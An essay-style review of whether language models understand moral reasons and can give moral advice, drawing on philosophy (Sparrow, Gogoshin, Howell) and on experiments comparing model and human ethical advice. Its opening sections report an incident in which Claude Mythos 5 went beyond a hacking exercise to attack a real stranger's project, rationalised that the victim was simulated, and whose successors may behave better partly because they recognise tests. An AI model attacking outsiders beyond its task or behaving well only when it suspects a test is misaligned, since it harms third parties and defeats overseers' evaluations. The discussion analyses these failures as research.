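Snoswell and colleagues separate understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and believe that language models are much better at understanding them. An incident in July 2026 supports this view. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a simulated target. The model went beyond the exercise and tried to attack a stranger's software project. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected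 real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined how the model had understood its victim. They went back to the point just before the attack and edited the model's notes on its work so far, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the victim was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then let the model continue in some runs, in a simulation where it could not hurt anyone, and in others asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

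The added information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four pieces of information, most of its answers described an attack as harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the notes with an instruction not to attack, and the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed the same inconsistency. Of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models the researchers compared, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt someone. The result depends somewhat on the question, since the researchers found a clear gap in only three models when they asked just whether the stranger was real.

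Depending on the model, the written reasoning contained explicit thought about harming real people in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack. When Mythos 5 did consider the stranger, it often concluded, for bad reasons, that the stranger was part of the simulation. For example, it took signs that the stranger used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the stranger was an AI. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found in any model's reasoning favoured the conclusion that the victim was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task.

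Newer Anthropic models behaved better in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while three later models did so in 1 per cent or fewer. But the later models also raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the later models have become more scrupulous or only better at recognising a test.

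The same doubt affects research on moral judgement in general. A vignette about a runaway trolley, with two options and a request for a rating, is easy to recognise as a test. If models answer differently when a prompt looks like a test, such vignettes may reveal little about how they respond to a man who writes about his father's care. People also behave better when observed, but psychologists can observe people who don't know they are in an experiment. This is harder with models that assess whether a situation is real.

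### Lack of understanding, or lack of control?

One could conclude that Mythos 5 never understood why it should not attack, and had merely learned to say, as people usually do, that an attack would harm someone. A person who understood the reason for an instruction not to attack would hardly have needed the instruction. Yet such an instruction stopped most of the model's attacks, while sixteen indications that the victim was a real outsider did not change what it did.

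The other reading is that the model understood well enough but did not act accordingly, which is a familiar human failing. A man may sincerely tell his children that everyone should pay their taxes, then leave a cash job off his tax return. Psychologists have described a similar gap in people with psychopathic traits, which seem to alter moral choices more than moral judgements.

The motivated reasoning fits this second reading better. The man knows that tax evasion is wrong, which is why he tells himself that the tax office won't miss the money. Similarly, the model would not have needed to argue that the person was fake if harm to a real person had counted for nothing in its reasoning. It may have learned from human writing to make excuses without understanding what they are for. But a system that produces an excuse that fits the offence understands at least something about what makes it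 an offence.

The comparison with people is limited, because the man with the cash job is one person, whose daughter can ask him about it, while the model's statement and its attack came from separate runs with no record of each other. Snoswell and colleagues cite work arguing that language models are not integrated individuals. If that is right, it may not mean much to say that the model knew better.

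The attacks show that Mythos 5 lacked moral competence, at least during long tasks, because the fact that should have stopped it had no effect on what it did. They do not show that it lacked moral understanding in Hills's sense, because her six abilities all concern judging and explaining. Researchers could learn more by asking the model about the harm mid-task, then letting it continue with its answer still in context. If it then stopped, it had understood the reason all along but had not acted on it. If it carried on, it would be much harder to believe that its answer showed any understanding.

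## Does moral advice need a life behind it?

Even a model that understood moral reasons and always acted on them might lack the standing to tell anyone what to do. The philosopher Raimond Gaita holds that what people can usefully say about a moral problem depends partly on how they have lived. Drawing on Gaita, Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that a machine can offer only a shallow imitation of moral advice.

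### Adam and the app

Sparrow imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely survive and live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack left no instructions. He is a moral philosopher who has argued throughout his career that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam, an only child, loves his father and cannot decide. A friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that reproduces very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam types in the details, does what the app suggests and sleeps well that night.

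Sparrow compares Adam with two other men. Brian uses an app to work out what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. When a car makes a funny noise, Charles takes it to a garage that a friend trusts and follows the engineer's advice without further thought. Neither man seems shallow, and both might be foolish to ignore the advice. If the engineer is wrong, Charles can tell himself that he chose sensibly given what he knew. Adam can't console himself this way, because any remorse he feels later will be about his own decision, not the app's calculations.

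Sparrow denies that the difference arises because ethics is just a matter of opinion, with no expertise for an app to reproduce. If no answer were better than any other, Adam would have nothing to struggle with. Sparrow grants that Brian and Charles are also responsible for their decisions in the relevant sense, but only if their problems become moral ones. For example, if Charles's brakes might fail and kill a passenger, he can leave the diagnosis to the garage, but he still has to decide whether to drive.

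### Whose dilemma, and whose advice?

Sparrow claims that a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Nobody can take over Adam's decision the way anyone could do Brian's sum for him, and Adam remains responsible for the decision whoever he asks. Sparrow separately claims that the force of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life.

The story about the app mainly supports the first claim, because the problem seems to be how Adam uses the advice more than where he gets it. If he had rung an uncle who once had to make the same decision about his own wife, asked him for a yes or a no, done as he was told and slept well, that would be nearly as shallow, even though the uncle's answer had a life behind it. If he had spent the evening arguing with the app about what his father would have wanted, changed his mind twice and lain awake until morning, it would be much harder to find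 fault with him, even though the app has never lived.

In support of the second claim, Sparrow observes that the same sentence can be profound when a morally exemplary person speaks it and banal on a tea towel. If moral truths worked like scientific ones, an ethics course could consist of a short handout telling students to be honest and not to harm people unnecessarily. He accepts that anyone can give Adam facts about his father's prospects or explain a moral theory to him. But he thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced the same or a similar dilemma and speaks about it seriously. We recognise that seriousness from the person's history, face and tone of voice. A machine has no such history and no expressive face, so he concludes that we could never tell a wise machine from a foolish one, and that a machine could at most advise us as a book does.

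Like Talat and colleagues, Sparrow cites slavery as a reason not to treat ethics as whatever most people currently believe. But the example doesn't favour advisers who have lived a human life, because slavery's defenders had lived one too, and many of them were entirely serious.

### Hal

*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) gives a different version of Adam's story, in which an AI called Hal has spent so much time with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam has to decide soon and thinks of tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. Nobody knows his father better than he does, so he asks himself who knows *him* best, and accepts Hal's offer of help. He realises that there is no perfect answer and that he will have to live with the decision either way. Gogoshin thinks this Adam deserves no moral criticism.

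That seems right, but the new story changes Adam as well as the machine. He now thinks hard about whom to ask and accepts that the decision is his, which may be why we judge him more kindly. Hal's ability to predict what Adam would choose is also less useful than it looks, because Adam can't choose, and the decision should arguably depend more on Zack's values than on his son's. Gogoshin accepts that a helpful adviser has to point out considerations that Adam has missed or given too little weight.

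*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a system that might do this. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but would take the user's own principles and values into account. Without having lived a human life, it could remind Adam, for example, that he has always said people should respect a dying person's wishes, and ask him whether Zack's life's work is any evidence of Zack's wishes.

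Gogoshin also answers the tea towel example: someone may assume that the manufacturer printed a message only to sell the towel, and still decide on reflection that the message is worth taking seriously. Gogoshin adds that people more often fail to do what they know is right than fail to know it, and that a machine may be better than a person at following its own advice. There is some reason to doubt the claim about machines, because Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project although it could say that doing so was harmful.

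### Books, strangers and people who have never been there

Sparrow's comparison with books is less damaging to machines than he intends, because some books have a life behind them. A man in Adam's position might learn more from a memoir by a woman who let her husband die than from anyone he knows, and he can judge from her writing whether she is serious without seeing her face. A medical ethics textbook fits the comparison better. A language model has learned from both kinds of book. If it tells Adam that many families find the following months harder than the decision, it may be drawing on hundreds of real lives, as a well-read librarian might. But a librarian could show him the books, while the model's claim may not be based on any actual families.

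An adviser's experience seems to matter more when the listener can't check the advice himself. Suppose a woman on the night bus tells Adam not to decide tonight if the doctors have given him until Friday. He knows nothing about her, but he can see for himself that she is right, so her life adds nothing to the advice. Then she tells him that he will forgive himself in the end. He can't check this, so whether he should believe her depends a great deal on whether she has been through something similar or knows people who have.

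But an adviser need not have faced the same problem. A hospital chaplain may never have had to make this decision about her own relative, but she may have sat with two hundred families who did. Most people would probably rather talk to her than to a man who made the decision once, in a hurry, and still boasts about how strong he was. The research by Ruttan and colleagues also suggests that someone who coped with a hardship may be harsh towards a person who is not coping.

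Sparrow could reply that the chaplain's authority also comes from her life, since she has spent years among grieving people. But if that kind of experience counts, it is less clear what a machine lacks, because a model has learned about far more families than she has, though only from text. A clearer difference is that she has to answer for what she says. She may meet Adam in the corridor the next morning, and if she has been careless, she may lose his trust and feel ashamed. A company can apologise for its model or pay compensation, but the model has nothing to lose by giving Adam bad advice.

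### Is it wrong to take someone's word for it?

Philosophers debated moral advice from apps before language models could give it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as Google Maps gives directions. He feels that something is wrong with relying on its answers even if they are correct. His example is part of a wider dispute about moral testimony, which means learning what is right or wrong from what other people say. Brick, in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, compares it with testimony about the weather. Learning from somebody else that it is raining seems just as good as looking out of the window, but many philosophers think it is bad to take a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, as the woman in Hills's example did.

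The dispute is about deference, which means holding a belief because somebody else holds it. A person who takes advice and comes to see the reason for it is not deferring. Howell thinks some kinds of deference are more troubling than others. He sees little wrong with relying on a biologist about whether an animal can suffer and drawing a moral conclusion from that. He finds it somewhat more troubling to rely on a priest who shares your values for how to balance those values in a particular case, such as whether to lie to your parents when they ask if they were good parents. He finds it most troubling to adopt a value you never held because the priest tells you to. Hal's advice resembles the second case, because it starts from Adam's own values.

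Howell is unconvinced by the obvious explanation for the unease, that moral advisers are hard to check, because we can seldom check what leading scientists tell us either. The importance of moral questions doesn't explain it, since some are as minor as whether burping at the table is wrong, and non-moral questions such as whether the rivets in an aeroplane's wing will hold can matter a great deal. Nor does disagreement about morality. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet a man who believed this only because somebody had told him would worry us more than one who deferred on a controversial question.

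In another of Howell's examples, which bears directly on Adam's app, you lose your moral views through amnesia and discover that you used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd to adopt the belief again for that reason, although you would happily trust your former self about your wife's name. Here the adviser has lived the same life as you. So the general unease about moral deference can't be due to the adviser not having lived a life, and it gives little support to Sparrow's second claim.

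Howell suggests that deferring to others on moral questions reveals or causes a shortcoming in the person who defers, but that it may still often be right, since not deferring risks acting wrongly. In Hills's terms, a correct answer from an app gives Adam at most knowledge, not understanding.

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, denies that there is anything wrong with deferring to someone else's moral judgement. In his example, the narrator's poor cousin needs somewhere to stay while he interviews for a job. The narrator has a tiny flat and a baby. He could put his cousin on the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with a spare couch. He doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay, so he asks Gina, who he knows is a reliable judge of such things. She tells him that the hotel would be "going over the top". Sreenivasan thinks the narrator may simply take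 her word for it.

Sreenivasan argues that some people have learned more about morality than others, partly because they have lived longer. Everyone accepts that children should defer to their parents, and it would be strange if the difference in what they know vanished on the day the children came of age. This need not support Sparrow, because the reason to rely on Gina is that she is usually right. She presumably learned about generosity by living, but her life matters only because it is how she came to be right. On this view, a model known to be equally reliable would do just as well. That condition is hard to meet, since changes of wording have often reversed models' verdicts.

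### Can people tell, and do they mind?

Several experiments have used a moral version of the Turing test, in which a computer passes if people cannot distinguish its answers from a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a student wrote the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from a class of 68.

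Before participants knew that a computer was involved, they rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, though not more compassionate. The advantage was consistent but mostly modest. The median participant preferred GPT-4 to the student in 3 more pairs than the reverse for intelligence, but only 1 more for trustworthiness, out of a possible 10. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes their apparent superiority to style.

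When Aharoni and colleagues then asked which passage in each pair came from a computer, participants were right about 71 per cent of the time. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, tested two versions of GPT-3.5. Its 230 participants correctly identified whether a person or the model had written an answer 64 per cent of the time with the older version and 71 per cent with the newer one. When the researchers shortened the older model's answers and added typing errors, the rate fell below 60 per cent but stayed above chance.

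In an experiment by Garcia and colleagues, participants agreed with the models more than with people about dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written. This may be prejudice against machines, but the researchers point out that participants could also have assumed that answers they liked came from a human.

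Students and members of the public are not a very demanding comparison, so Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that participants rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The model may have seen some of the columns in training, because its training data covered part of the period in which they were published.

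Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 columns that appeared after the release of the GPT-4 model they tested. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to his style. In a pilot, people rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. The participants included a small panel of clergy and academics, who chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's in 55.5 per cent of comparisons, too small a lead to rule out chance.

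In the main experiment, 642 people chose between a human expert and the AI under one of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The large rise between the first two conditions is hard to interpret because the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The difference between the last two conditions, only about 7 percentage points, is a fairer measure of how much the label matters. In four of the dilemmas, seeing the advice made people less keen on the AI. One of these was about whether to move someone's unattended things on a beach, where Appiah had told readers plainly what to do and GPT-4 was more abstract.

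### Following an adviser one distrusts

People may say they distrust a machine's moral advice and still follow it. Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in Britain everyday dilemmas with advice that GPT-4o had written. In one dilemma, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice changed judgements about equally in both groups.

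In a second experiment, participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave half of them absurd answers, such as telling someone whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. These participants gave it terrible ratings. But when it later advised them about a dilemma such as the laptop, they changed their minds about as much as people who had received sensible answers.

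The third experiment tested whether good reasons made the advice more persuasive. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people, giving sensible reasons, no reasons, or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while ridiculous reasons pushed people towards the opposite choice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model as long as its advice seems good enough. This worries them because deference does little for a person's moral understanding.

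The evidence for deference is less clear than that. Anyone who reads about the laptop can see that an extra $100 is a reason to sell it online, so the sensible reasons may have told participants little new. A dilemma with a good reason that most people overlook would be a better test. If participants changed their minds no more often when the advice mentioned that reason, the evidence for deference would be much stronger.

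People sometimes raise Sparrow's objection unprompted. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned a robot's moral authority even when its advice agreed with their own view. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

### What do people's preferences show?

These experiments show that readers find models' moral advice clear, sensible and useful, at least when it is brief and about somebody else's problem. That is evidence against the idea that advice must sound hollow if it comes from a system that hasn't lived a human life. It is weaker evidence that the advice is good, since nobody in these experiments had to follow it and live with the result. Readers may also prefer an answer because it is well written or tells them what they already think.

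The preferences can't show whether a model has the authority to advise, because participants weren't told the source of the passages, which Sparrow considers important. Only seven participants in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues suspected that a machine had written any of the passages, and most thought that undergraduates had. When they called the writer of a GPT-4 passage trustworthy, they were judging an imagined person. Sparrow could say that GPT-4's words seemed to have authority only because readers assumed that someone who had lived a human life wrote them.

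Telling people that the advice came from a machine doesn't settle the question either, because their ratings then show how much they trust a machine, not how much they should. Readers might also rate marriage advice lower if they learned that a twenty-year-old or an immigrant had written it. Doing so because of the writer's age may be reasonable, while doing so because the writer is an immigrant is prejudice, and we couldn't distinguish the two from the ratings alone.

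Whether it matters that a model hasn't lived a human life depends on what Adam wants from it. If he wants to know what to ask the doctors, or whether he has forgotten something his father once said, he can judge the help for himself. But he may want to be told that he will be able to live with having let his father die. A widower can tell him that from experience, while the only truthful reassurance from a model would be that other people have managed it. Adam would have reason to check even that, since Aharoni and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted court briefs citing cases that a language model had made up.
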